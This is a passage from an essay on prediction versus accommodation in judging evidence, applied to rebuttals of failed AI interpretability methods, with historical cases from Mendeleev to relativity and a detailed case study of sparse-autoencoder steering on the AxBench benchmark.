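The argument for crediting a successful forecaster assumes that readers are unsure how reliable the forecaster's method is. If they know that somebody is guessing, they should attribute a run of correct calls to luck. The argument also assumes that whether someone predicts or accommodates gives no information about the outcome. Maher imagines an experimenter who has tossed the coin in advance and shows people the first 99 results only if the hundredth was heads. An accommodator, who has seen those results, is then sure to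 be right in saying "heads", while a guesser, who hasn't, is sure to be wrong. Similarly, if a company let its researchers publish forecasts only after a private trial had gone well, most of the forecasts would come true, but this would be weak evidence of anyone's judgment.

Maher's scientific example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who found a repeating pattern in the properties of the chemical elements and used the gaps in it to describe elements that nobody had discovered. Chemists had had little respect for the search for such patterns. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, somebody asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Maher argues that Mendeleev's successes made chemists take seriously both his table and the method of looking for such patterns.

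In 1996 the philosopher Eric Barnes raised much the same difficulty that Howson raised with his collection of computers. As Douglas and Magnus put it, if a large community is calling coins, someone with a perfect record just looks like a lottery winner. No real community is large enough to produce 99 correct guesses by luck, but researchers usually make only a handful of forecasts. If a thousand people each answer ten yes-or-no questions at random, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one gets all ten right. Readers who doubted that anybody could forecast such things should still doubt it if they hear only about that one person.

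### When everyone can see the pattern

In 2001 Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example, making the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. One person predicts the first 99 and another watches them, and both expect the alternation to continue. Now we trust them about equally on the hundredth toss, even though one predicted and the other accommodated.

Lange's explanation uses the idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims joined by "and" in which establishing one gives no reason to believe the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that the sun is made of helium, August 3, 2017 falls on a Thursday, and 17 is a prime number. A random-looking list of tosses seems arbitrary in this way, so the first 99 entries are no guide to the last. When somebody predicts all 99, we conclude that something connects them after all, though we can't see what.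 When the tosses alternate, we can see the connection without the predictor's help.

The arithmetic of the original case also explains this. Even if there seemed to be only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the coin always alternates, 99 alternating tosses make that overwhelmingly probable, whether or not anyone predicted them.

Lange thinks that people who build hypotheses to fit known evidence tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. Ruth's original explanation of the lie-detecting probe's failures gives a single cause, dilution by harmless words, so it is not an arbitrary conjunction. Suppose she had instead blamed dilution for the long replies, refund policies for some of the short ones, and ambiguity for eleven others. Evidence of dilution would then be no reason to believe the other two explanations. The whole list might still be correct, but a reader who saw no connection between its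 parts would have good reason to want a successful forecast before relying on it for new replies.

Worrall rejects both accounts in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*. He argues that Maher's is best regarded as a less well-formulated version of his own, and that Lange's diagnosis of the coin cases is wrong. Readers of rebuttals don't have to settle this dispute, because all three accounts treat prediction as a clue to something else.

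### The archer

Roger White argued in 2003 that we need to explain why the theorist selected a theory that implies the data, when they might have selected one that doesn't. People often try to explain why the theory itself fits the data, and say that if nobody built it to fit, only its truth can explain why it does. This is a mistake, because whether a theory implies certain data is a matter of logic, and nothing caused it to be so.

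The theorist may have designed the theory to imply the data, or they may have been reliably aimed at the truth, meaning that whatever led them to the theory gave them a good chance of getting it right. White compares the theorist to an archer, whose bull's-eye is evidence of good aim unless they walked up to the target and pushed the arrow in by hand. Likewise, a theory's fit with the data is evidence of the theorist's aim only if they didn't design it to fit.

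White thinks that some of this advantage would remain even for a reader who had all the theorist's evidence, because good aim also depends on how well people weigh evidence and how accurate their senses and instruments are. Nobody, including the theorist, can inspect these things completely. A reader with all of Omar's notes could still wonder whether his way of diagnosing failures is any good, and the 91 percent on shortened replies would still be a reason to think it is.

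White therefore calls this a strong form of predictivism. The label seems too strong, because prediction still matters only as a sign of good aim. But White shows that good aim may stay partly hidden however much the author publishes. If a reader knows that Omar's judgment led him to the same explanation as Lena's before the result, his success also supports her explanation, though it is not evidence of her judgment.

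### From building a theory to backing it

Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, asks readers to imagine choosing between two financial advisers to invest an inheritance. Both can explain in detail why prices moved as they did over the past five years, but one gave the explanation beforehand and the other afterward. Many people would prefer the first adviser, which seems to commit them to what Barnes calls biographicalism, the view that facts about scientists' lives are relevant to assessing their theories. Many philosophers reject that view, partly for the practical reason that historians may not uncover what a scientist knew and intended until years after the dispute is over.

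Barnes proposes looking at people's grounds for endorsing a theory rather than at how the theory was built. Someone endorses a theory, in this sense, by publicly giving it a probability at least as high as the reader's own, and high enough that later success would add to the endorser's credibility. A result counts as predicted if the endorsement did not rest on having observed it. Suppose Omar got the length explanation from a colleague who had built it to fit the 91 percent, but Omar didn't know about that result and backed the explanation for his own reasons. On Barnes's view, Omar has still predicted the result. Prediction also becomes a matter of degree, because someone who gives an explanation a probability of 90 percent has predicted its consequences more strongly than someone who gives it 60 percent.

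Barnes thinks an endorsement can affect a reader both before and after the result is known. Beforehand, the reader can infer that a competent endorser has reasons, even without knowing what they are, which is close to Keynes's remark about prior grounds. If the prediction succeeds, the result also confirms the background beliefs behind those reasons.

In a review of *The Paradox of Predictivism* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Clark Glymour calls the argument for the first step "rather worse than unconvincing". He objects that people may endorse a theory only because they started out more confident than others, and that scientists have often endorsed theories on what later looked like insufficient evidence. He finds the argument about what happens after the result much more convincing. His assessment seems right for rebuttals too. Defenders of a method are usually confident in it, so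 an announcement alone should change readers' minds very little.

In the example of the ten possible culprits, the reader gave the core claim, C, a probability of 0.087 after the probe failed. Suppose she thinks Omar is equally likely to have good grounds for blaming the averaging or to be guessing. Allowing for the chance that C is false, he has a 7.4 percent chance of success if he has good grounds and a 2.8 percent chance if he is guessing. When he succeeds, her confidence that he had good grounds rises from 50 to 73 percent, and her probability for C rises to 0.64. It would have risen to 0.34 if she had known he was guessing, and to 0.75 if she had known he had good grounds. A defender who tried all ten corrections would have been equally likely to succeed with or without good judgment, so success would not change her opinion of the defender.

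### What the suspect knew

Mortera and Thompson calculate the probability of guilt in their invented murder trial with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain claim and an arrow from one claim to another shows that the first affects the probability of the second. When somebody enters a new fact, software updates the probabilities of the other claims.

They begin with a 50 percent probability that the defendant is guilty. Four facts count against him: he fled, he had blood on his clothes, a local resident had seen nobody else near the park except the victim, and he refused to answer police questions. Three arrows lead to the node for his later statement that the killer was Samoan, from the nodes for who the killer was, whether the DNA report supports the Samoan story, and whether the defendant knew about the report.

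| Evidence entered | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| The four incriminating facts | 97% |
| Those facts and his statement | 99% |
| All of that and the DNA report, leaving open what he knew | 84% |
| The same, if he did not know about the report when he spoke | 36% |
| The same, if he already knew about it | over 90% |

The statement alone makes him look slightly guiltier, because a real witness would have had only a 1 percent chance of seeing a Samoan killer, while a liar would have had a 5 percent chance of inventing one. Mortera and Thompson put the liar's figure higher because of stereotypes that Samoan men are big and tough.

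A rough calculation comes close to the last two figures. The four facts put the odds on guilt at about 38 to 1. If he had not heard about the report, his statement multiplies the odds by 5, which is the liar's 5 percent divided by the witness's 1 percent. The DNA profile is about 300 times as probable if it came from a Samoan, so the report divides the odds by 300. The resulting odds are 38 × 5 / 300 = 0.63, a probability of about 39 percent. If he had heard about the report, the liar's 5 percent becomes 100 percent, and the probability of guilt rises to about 93 percent.

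Asking whether the evidence is old or new wouldn't help. Whichever came first, his statement or the DNA report, is the old evidence, and the other is the new.

The probabilities are Mortera and Thompson's judgments, and the result depends heavily on the 5 percent. If an uninformed liar had a 50 percent chance of naming a Samoan, the probability of guilt would be about 86 percent on the rough calculation, even if the defendant had spoken first.

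Readers of a rebuttal often can't tell whether the author saw the result before coming up with the explanation that fits it. A dated forecast can settle this, provided that the author couldn't have run the test privately beforehand. Readers then have to estimate how likely an author with a mistaken explanation would have been to forecast the same result.

### When a defender's forecast should count for more

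Earlier forecasts help readers judge the next one. Suppose Omar writes another rebuttal in circumstances like the first, again blames one of ten possible causes, and again succeeds. The reader's confidence that he diagnoses failures on good grounds rises from 73 to 88 percent. If he fails, that confidence falls only to 72 percent, because even a good diagnostician will usually fail when the core claim is probably false. Omar therefore risks little of his reputation by merely naming a cause.

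A forecaster risks more if he also states a probability. Suppose he makes ten forecasts and gives each a 90 percent chance of coming true. If nine do, that record is about 40 times as probable if the true rate is 90 percent than if it is 50 percent. If only six do, the record is about 18 times as probable at the 50 percent rate. Readers can't check a forecast such as "this should help" in the same way. Some alignment researchers, such as Stephen Casper, have published forecasts with probabilities attached.

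A probability is more informative when other people would have given a different one. If Omar gives a success an 80 percent chance and his critics give it 20, a success is four times as probable on his view as on theirs, and a failure is four times as probable on their view as on his, so either result would favor one side. If the critics had given it 75 percent, a success would hardly favor Omar, however confident he had been.

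The tosses in Maher's example are independent, but a defender's forecasts may all depend on the same fact. If Omar forecasts that the probe will recover on shortened replies from five different companies, all five results may depend on whether averaging was the problem. Five successes would then be little better evidence of his judgment than one. The record must also include his failed forecasts, or readers may mistake luck for judgment, as they might if they heard only about the luckiest of a thousand guessers.

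A record of successful predictions is less reassuring if nobody can explain it. Douglas and Magnus give the example of Bode's law, a formula for the sizes of the planets' orbits. It correctly predicted the distance to Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, but no theory explained why it should work. Astronomers later found Neptune far from where the formula predicted.

### When readers can check the explanation themselves

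According to Douglas and Magnus, the philosopher Harker thinks prediction is a fallible sign that a theory explains things well, and is unnecessary wherever people can assess the explanation directly. Suppose a reader downloads the probe, sees its word-by-word readings jump at each false claim, and finds that the accuracy recovers when she deletes the harmless words. If this makes her 98 percent sure of the length explanation, Omar's reputation can't add much, because even evidence that tripled the odds would bring her only to about 99 percent.

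White would say that she still learns something from Omar's forecast, because she may have misread her own checks. This matters little when the mechanism is as simple as averaging. It matters more when the explanation is about what a model represents internally, since researchers can share all their data and still disagree about what the data mean.

If readers already know how reliable Omar's judgment is but can't check his data, they learn nothing new about his judgment when his forecast succeeds. The forecast also gave him a motive to distort the data. Dellsén concludes that readers should prefer accommodation in such a case.

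A reader who has confirmed the length explanation herself still has a reason to remember that Omar forecast the result. His next rebuttal may be about a company's private model, and then she won't be able to check it herself.

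## What the record of science shows

If a successful forecast deserves extra credit, we might expect scientists to have given it. Brush (1995), in *Dynamics of Theory Change*, asks whether scientists, other things being equal, give more weight to successful new predictions than to successful deductions of facts they already knew. Few historians had checked, and philosophers had mostly asked what scientists ought to do.

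### Mendeleev's missing elements

Predictivists often cite the periodic table. In the usual account, chemists were only mildly impressed that Mendeleev's table fitted the 62 known elements, which he had arranged by atomic weight. Then other chemists discovered three of the missing elements he had described: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. The Royal Society awarded him its Davy Medal in 1882, after the first two discoveries. Maher argued that adding two elements to the 62 could hardly have made chemists so much more confident about the third prediction unless chemists gave forecasts extra weight.

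In *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, Scerri and Worrall (2001) examined the historical records. The citation for the medal praises the regularity among known elements and doesn't mention new ones. The Society gave the medal jointly to Lothar Meyer, who had essentially the same table but had not predicted new elements. Mendeleev also made many predictions that failed. Of nine that one historian lists as "later predictions", four were wrong. In 1904 he calculated an atomic weight of 0.17 for the element he thought made up the ether. People who judge him only by gallium, scandium and germanium are using a selected sample.

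Brush had found no sign in other historical cases that scientists gave forecasts special weight, but in 1996 he concluded that Mendeleev's case was an exception. Chemistry journals mentioned the periodic law more often after the discovery of gallium. Scerri and Worrall used Brush's counts to argue against his conclusion. Of 197 journal articles that mentioned the law between 1871 and 1890, 132 did not mention the confirmed forecasts, and neither did 33 of the 76 textbooks that mentioned the law.

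This silence seems weaker evidence than Scerri and Worrall suggest. The forecasts concerned three elements out of more than sixty, yet 43 of the 76 textbooks mentioned them, including 24 of the 32 published after 1885. Brush claimed only that chemists gave more credit for a forecast element than for a known one, "But not thirty-one times as much!" He ranked the known elements as a whole first among their reasons for accepting the law, corrections to accepted atomic weights second, and the new elements third. Still, a textbook author may have mentioned gallium because it makes a good story, so the counts can't show how much weight chemists gave it.

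Later historians still disagree about how much Mendeleev's forecasts counted. Kragh (2011), in *The Periodic Table in a National Context*, finds that the forecasts were the main reason the periodic system appealed to Danish chemists. Schindler, in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, argues that they carried extra weight, but only because they revealed that the pattern among the elements was real. Pulkkinen (2018), in *The Value of Completeness*, thinks neither side should use the case as evidence, because Mendeleev could make his forecasts only after he had accommodated the known elements.

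The argon case is the most useful part of the story for judging rebuttals. It began as a negative result for the periodic table. In 1895 Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay reported that this new gas seemed to have an atomic weight of about 40, and the table had no gap for it. Mendeleev suggested that the gas was nitrogen in molecules of three atoms. Rayleigh and Ramsay considered a mixture of two unknown elements, 93.3 percent with a weight of 37 and 6.7 percent with a weight of 82. The only reason to propose those proportions was that they give an average of 40.

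The lasting solution was to add a new column to the table for argon and similar gases. This was also an accommodation, but Mendeleev called it a "glorious confirmation", and according to Scerri and Worrall other chemists were impressed too. They explain that the new column could easily have failed, because each of the four new gases had to fall between the right neighbors in atomic weight without disrupting the old pattern. In 1897 Ramsay also pointed out that the pattern would be more regular if there were another such gas with a weight of about 20, and the next year he and a colleague found neon. Chemists had two accommodations of the same anomaly, and they gave credit to the one that other facts could have contradicted.

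### The white spot and the eclipse

In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered his wave theory of light for a prize of the French Academy. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, noticed an apparently absurd consequence of the theory. If light from a small hole falls on an opaque disc, there should be a bright spot in the middle of its shadow. The spot turned out to exist. Worrall studied the Academy's report on this seemingly ideal case for predictivism and found no sign that the judges gave the spot more weight than Fresnel's explanation of the fringes at a straight edge, which physicists had known about for decades. If anything, they stressed the fringes more. Schindler, who defends a form of predictivism, accepts this reading.

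General relativity allows a closer comparison, because Einstein explained a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit and predicted the bending of starlight. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, found that in the first few years after the 1919 eclipse, most physicists who commented in print gave the two results equal weight. Experts later regarded Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence, partly because the measurements were better and partly because the orbit tested a deeper part of the theory. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly gave the bending extra credit because it had been predicted. He also cites one astronomer who did.

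Brush argues that the bending of light was at first less secure evidence for relativity than Mercury's orbit because it was new. Astronomers had spent decades trying and failing to explain Mercury's orbit within Newton's theory, so another good explanation was unlikely to turn up, but nobody had yet had time to look for other explanations of the bending. Critics soon proposed that an extended solar atmosphere might refract the light. Supporters of relativity answered that an atmosphere dense enough to do so would slow down passing comets. It took about ten years before they could plausibly say that no other theory gave the right figure.

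Contrary to the usual advice about rebuttals, an explanation that fits an alignment method's failure deserves considerable credit even without a forecast if many people have tried for years to explain that failure and not succeeded. But most rebuttals answer a paper that came out a few weeks or months earlier. Few people have tried to explain the failure by then, so the fact that Ruth's explanation fits rules out very little.

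Historical accident also affected which results counted as forecasts. Brush (2010), in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, recalls that an earlier version of Einstein's theory implied only half the correct deflection. A German expedition went to Crimea to test it during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians arrested the astronomers. With good measurements, they would have found twice the deflection Einstein had forecast. He would then have published the final theory in 1915 to explain a known failure, though its equations might have been the same. It is hard to believe that those equations are better supported because the 1914 test was prevented.

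The forecast had practical benefits, because it led astronomers to make observations they might not have made for years and made physicists who had ignored relativity take it seriously. It also gave the observers a figure to aim for. Mayo quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that when a theorist makes a genuine forecast, the experimenter knows the theoretical result beforehand. That knowledge can bias an observer toward the forecast or against it. Heber Curtis, an astronomer who disliked relativity, had one photographic plate from the 1918 eclipse that agreed very well with Einstein. He averaged it with another that showed no effect and concluded that Einstein was wrong.

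Quantum mechanics is a stronger case against the idea that scientists wait for forecasts. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger published it in 1925 and 1926, and specialists in atomic physics had accepted it by 1927, before anybody had confirmed one of its forecasts. It solved puzzles that the older quantum theory could not, and they found it beautiful. But C. W. Oseen, an influential member of the Nobel committee, insisted on a successful forecast, which delayed the prize until the discovery of the positron supplied one in 1932. Brush finds that theories in this period generally won acceptance faster by explaining known facts than by forecasting new ones.

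### What a case history can settle

These cases show that good scientists don't always insist on forecasts. They are much less useful for deciding how much credit a forecast deserves, because scientists can be wrong about how to weigh evidence. Even a unanimous Academy could have undervalued the white spot. We also study these theories because they succeeded. A fair test would include theories that made an impressive forecast and later failed, as well as explanations that fitted all the evidence and turned out to be worthless.

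It is also hard to find out why scientists changed their minds. Brush went through studies of how relativity was received in nine countries and found 137 scientists, mathematicians and textbook authors named as supporters of the theory, but reasons given for only 26. The best-known theories usually fitted old facts and predicted new ones at about the same time, as Douglas and Magnus point out, so it is hard to tell which of the two impressed people. Douglas and Magnus quote Harker's verdict that historical examples "fuel, but don't settle, the debates".

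### Climate models tuned to the past

A dispute about climate models more closely resembles the case of a defender who adjusts a method after it fails. Many climate scientists think that once modelers have tuned a model to past records, they shouldn't also count those records as evidence for it. Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that there is nothing wrong with using the same data for both purposes. On a Bayesian view, tuning tests hypotheses, because it compares versions of a model by how probable each makes the data. The same data can also favor one model over another.

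Mathias Frisch (2015), in *Predictivism and Old Evidence*, replies that a successful forecast can still confirm a tuned model more than its match with the data used in tuning. A simplified example shows why someone might think so. Over the long run, the warming in a model is roughly

warming = sensitivity × forcing

where forcing is the change in the balance of energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, in watts per square meter, and sensitivity is how many degrees the planet warms for each watt. One invented model has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a past forcing of 2, and another has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a past forcing of 1. Both give 0.8 degrees of past warming. But doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square meter, for which the models forecast 1.5 and 3 degrees.

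Jeffrey Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth Century Climate Model Response and Climate Sensitivity*, found that climate models which all reproduced the twentieth century's warming differed by about a factor of two in the forcing they used. The more sensitive models used less forcing. Much of the difference came from the cooling effect of airborne particles, which scientists knew only roughly.

Steele and Werndl can accept this example. If both models make the past record equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record doesn't favor either. The remaining disagreement is about whether scientists can tell how easily a bad model could have been tuned to fit. If they can, they can discount the fit directly. If the model is too complicated for them to tell, a successful forecast gives them evidence that the tuned fit doesn't. Syrjänen also allows this modest advantage.

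Northcott, in *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics*, describes when tuning is harmless. Astronomers can work out the mass of a new moon of Jupiter from the motion of nearby objects because nobody doubts the theory of gravity they use. Economists are usually in a worse position. If the dollar rises today, they can explain it by interest rates, manufacturing figures, foreign politics or several other plausible causes, though few of them could have forecast the rise. A failed alignment method is usually closer to the economic case, because its critics doubt the core claim and anyone who knows the field can think of several excuses for the failure. If a defender retunes the method until it matches the baseline on the critics' data, it would help to know whether a method everyone agrees is useless could also match the baseline after the same amount of tuning.

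### When researchers had to declare their outcomes first

Counting the results of many studies avoids the problem of choosing famous cases. Researchers who preregister a study publicly record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. If many reported successes depend on choices made after seeing the data, the success rate should fall when researchers have to preregister.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in a public registry, only 2 (8 percent) found a significant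 benefit.

Other things changed besides the new rules. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit, and earlier researchers may have found the most effective drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed and trials with industry money were no more likely to succeed. They also noticed that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the main one. If the researchers running those trials had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported a success.

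Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports from roughly the same period. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish it before anyone knows the result. They took all 71 registered reports they could find and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers presented as tests of a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

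Some of this gap may come from the choice of hypotheses. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may repeat a study because they doubt it. But even among the registered reports of original research, the first hypothesis was supported in only half. Researchers may also choose registered reports when they expect a negative result, since the journal has promised to publish the study whatever the result.

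Suppose, though, that hypotheses in ordinary papers were really right no more often than those in registered reports. Then for every 96 published successes there would have been about 122 failures, only 4 of them published. Researchers would have had to leave the other 118 or so unpublished, or turn them into successes by changing the hypothesis or the analysis. The comparison can't show how often they did each, because registered reports prevent both.

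Both studies are good evidence of selective reporting, which is a reason to distrust a paper that merely says its results came out as predicted. But they are not evidence for predictivism, because they only count how often hypotheses succeeded. A lower success rate doesn't show that the successful hypotheses are more likely to be true because they came before the data. Testing that would require comparing hypotheses that fit their original data equally well, some proposed before that data and some after, to see which do better on new data.

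*High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) could not have isolated the benefit of preregistration, because it had no comparison group of laboratories that worked without it. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's experiments, using large samples and preregistration. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86 percent of the replications succeeded. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Protzko and colleagues had said that they preregistered all their analyses, but they had not preregistered the one behind the headline claim, and they had chosen it knowing the data. The retraction doesn't show that the 16 effects are false.

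### The case against preregistration

Mark Rubin, the methodologist who thought that reviewers can spot contorted hypotheses, argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020) that a record of what the researcher planned adds nothing if readers have a clear reason for the hypothesis and the analysis, open data and code, and a demonstration that the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. He is applying to research practice the Bayesian argument that it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first.

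Aba Szollosi and Chris Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. They blame psychology's failed replications on theories flexible enough to explain almost anything. A good theory is hard to change without ruining its explanation. If a theory could have explained the opposite result equally well, registering one of its possible predictions doesn't improve it, and the researcher can adjust it again if the prediction fails. They would rather have scientists criticize the theory itself.

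Defenders of preregistration can grant much of this. In *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, Lakens (2019) says the purpose of preregistration is to let other people judge how severe a test was. Severity depends partly on what the researcher would have done with a different result, which open data don't reveal. A reader who has Ruth's data can try other layers and other definitions of a lie, but can't see the three sets of long replies she tried her explanation on before she found one that suited it, unless she publishes those too.

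Szollosi and Donkin's objection still applies to forecasts in alignment. Suppose a defender registers the forecast that a retuned probe will beat the baseline on new replies, and plans to blame the choice of layer again if it doesn't. A success would be evidence, because the forecast could have failed. But under this plan, a failure wouldn't count against the core claim. The defender could fix this by also registering which result would count against it. Critics could then argue about that threshold before anyone had a score to defend.

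## A case in full: sparse autoencoders and the AxBench steering result

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would let them both understand and control language models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with much simpler ways of steering a model, and the SAEs did badly. Other researchers have since blamed this on the choice of features, the kind of SAE and the labels on the features. The last of these rebuttals also tested parts of the earlier ones, so readers can see how well each explanation held up.

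### How a feature steers a model

An SAE's encoder turns the activations at one layer of a model into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as baseball. The decoder has a direction for every feature. It rebuilds the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number. To steer a model toward baseball, an experimenter adds more of the baseball direction while the model is writing:

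steered x = x + α × m × v

where x is the model's activations, v is the feature's direction, m is a typical high value for that feature, and α is the steering strength. If α is too small, nothing changes. If it is too large, the text falls apart. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned up a feature for hair. At a moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength it just repeated the word "hair".

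SAE training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so someone has to label the features afterward. Wu and colleagues took their labels from Neuronpedia, a website where language models have labeled features based on the texts that activate them.

### The result

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, AxBench, and ran it on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each layer they studied. Each concept was the Neuronpedia label of an SAE feature, so the SAE always had a feature that supposedly matched. For each concept, the steered model answered ten instructions. The researchers used five answers to choose the steering strength and the other five to score the method.

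Another language model acted as judge. It rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples from their own later experiments. With an alcohol feature turned up, a model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this response 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a China feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending the sights of Beijing. The judge gave that answer 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall.

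These are the AxBench scores for the larger model, Gemma 2 9B, at two of its layers:

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | A trained change to the model's activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | A small trained addition to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction per concept, learned from labeled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
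| Difference in means | Average activations on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | The feature with the matching Neuronpedia label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | The feature that best detects the concept in labeled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The SAEs scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. They also scored below difference in means, which takes only a subtraction. Choosing features with labeled examples, as in the last row, didn't help.

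The core claim is that SAEs find concepts the model uses, so turning up a feature brings its concept into the text. This claim implies a good AxBench score only if the label is accurate, the SAE is good, and the feature affects the model's output as well as responding to its input. Wu and colleagues partly blamed poor labels and asked whether better ones would help.

### Blaming the choice of features

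Arad and colleagues argue that many features detect something in the input but have little effect on the output. They had good reason to suspect this, because earlier studies had found that the texts that activate a feature are an unreliable guide to the effect of amplifying it.

Their remedy is a quick test of each feature. They first convert the feature's direction into the twenty words, or pieces of words, that it should most strongly promote. They then turn the feature up sharply after the neutral opening "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked of those words. The output score is the increase in

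(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

where rank is the word's place among all the words the model might write next. The hair feature scored 0.81. A feature in layer 8, whose words were all versions of "primary", scored about 0.000005. Turning it up made the model write "school" again and again, as though it had just read "primary".

After removing every feature with an output score below 0.1, Arad and colleagues got average AxBench scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement on the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported.

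Much of that improvement did not come from the filter. When they ran the same SAEs without it, they got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. The filter raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 but only 21 percent at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain over AxBench was present without the filter. They suggest that their sample of instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher unfiltered scores. They used a different judge from AxBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

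Arad and colleagues also averaged in a different order. AxBench combines the three ratings for each answer into a score and then averages the scores, whereas they averaged each rating over the answers and then combined the averages. Suppose one fluent answer is all about baseball and ignores the instruction, while another follows the instruction and never mentions baseball. Each scores 0 on AxBench, so the average is 0. But the average ratings are 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, which combine to 1.2. Averaging first never lowers a score, and it raises the score most when a method can't include the concept and follow the instruction in the same answer. The rival methods' scores weren't raised this way, because Arad and colleagues copied them from AxBench.

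The filter also removes from the average any concept whose feature fails the test, rather than finding a better feature for it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 features steer well and score 0.8, and the other 900 score 0.1. The average is 0.17, about what AxBench reported. If a filter keeps 100 features, 60 of them good, the average rises to 0.52. Both averages are correct, but somebody who wants a model to talk about a particular concept still has only a 10 percent chance that its feature is a good one. The higher average is relevant to somebody who is willing to steer toward any concept the SAE handles well.

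Arad and colleagues meet Worrall's standard because they did not need the AxBench scores to build their explanation. They defined the output score by a feature's effect on the next word, and the AxBench results could have shown that this effect was irrelevant to steering whole answers. They did choose among four thresholds, and the layer 20 scores rose from 0.325 to 0.373, fell to 0.338 and then rose to 0.546. Luck can't account for very much of the best of these four scores unless few features survived the strictest threshold.

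Better evidence for the filter came from another team. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 new SAEs on three models and tested the output score on them. Selecting features by output score raised the average steering score by 71 to 80 percent, from 0.133 to 0.233 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.142 to 0.255 on Gemma 2 9B and from 0.171 to 0.292 on Qwen 2.5 3B. Arad and colleagues had tested only Gemma models and listed that as a limitation, so the Qwen result is use-novel for their explanation. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival filter and had no motive to make this one look good. The result strongly supports the modest claim that the output score picks out features that steer better than average. It doesn't solve the problem of the missing concepts, and even the filtered scores were low.

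The support for the core claim is even weaker. A direction could get a high output score just by pushing the model toward a few related words, even if the model doesn't use it to represent a concept. Arad and colleagues also found that features rarely have both a high output score and a high input score, which measures whether the words that activate a feature are the ones it promotes. If the features that recognize hair are mostly different from the ones that make a model write about hair, then a feature's label is a poor guide to steering with it, which explains the AxBench result but also confirms part of it.

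### Blaming the kind of SAE

Wang and colleagues' main aim was to test whether SAEs with more understandable features also steer better, rather than to defend SAEs. They used SAEs of five designs and six levels of density, with from about 50 to about 820 features active at once. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model could use descriptions of its features to pick out the texts that activate them, and compared this with the SAE's steering score.

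The link between how understandable an SAE was and how well it steered was weak, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298 (1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated). The more understandable of two SAEs steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and fell as more features were active, to 0.18 at 160 active features and −0.22 at 520.

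This suggests another reason for the AxBench result. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that AxBench used fairly dense SAEs because those were the ones with labels on Neuronpedia. Sparser SAEs might have done better.

This is the weakest of the three rebuttals. Even if sparse SAEs show a strong link between how understandable they are and how well they steer, they could all steer badly, with the more understandable ones only slightly better. There were also only 15 SAEs at each of the six density levels, and the link was statistically significant at just one level. Wang and colleagues noticed the pattern after dividing up their data and gave no strong reason to have expected it, so it needs a test on new data before it can explain much.

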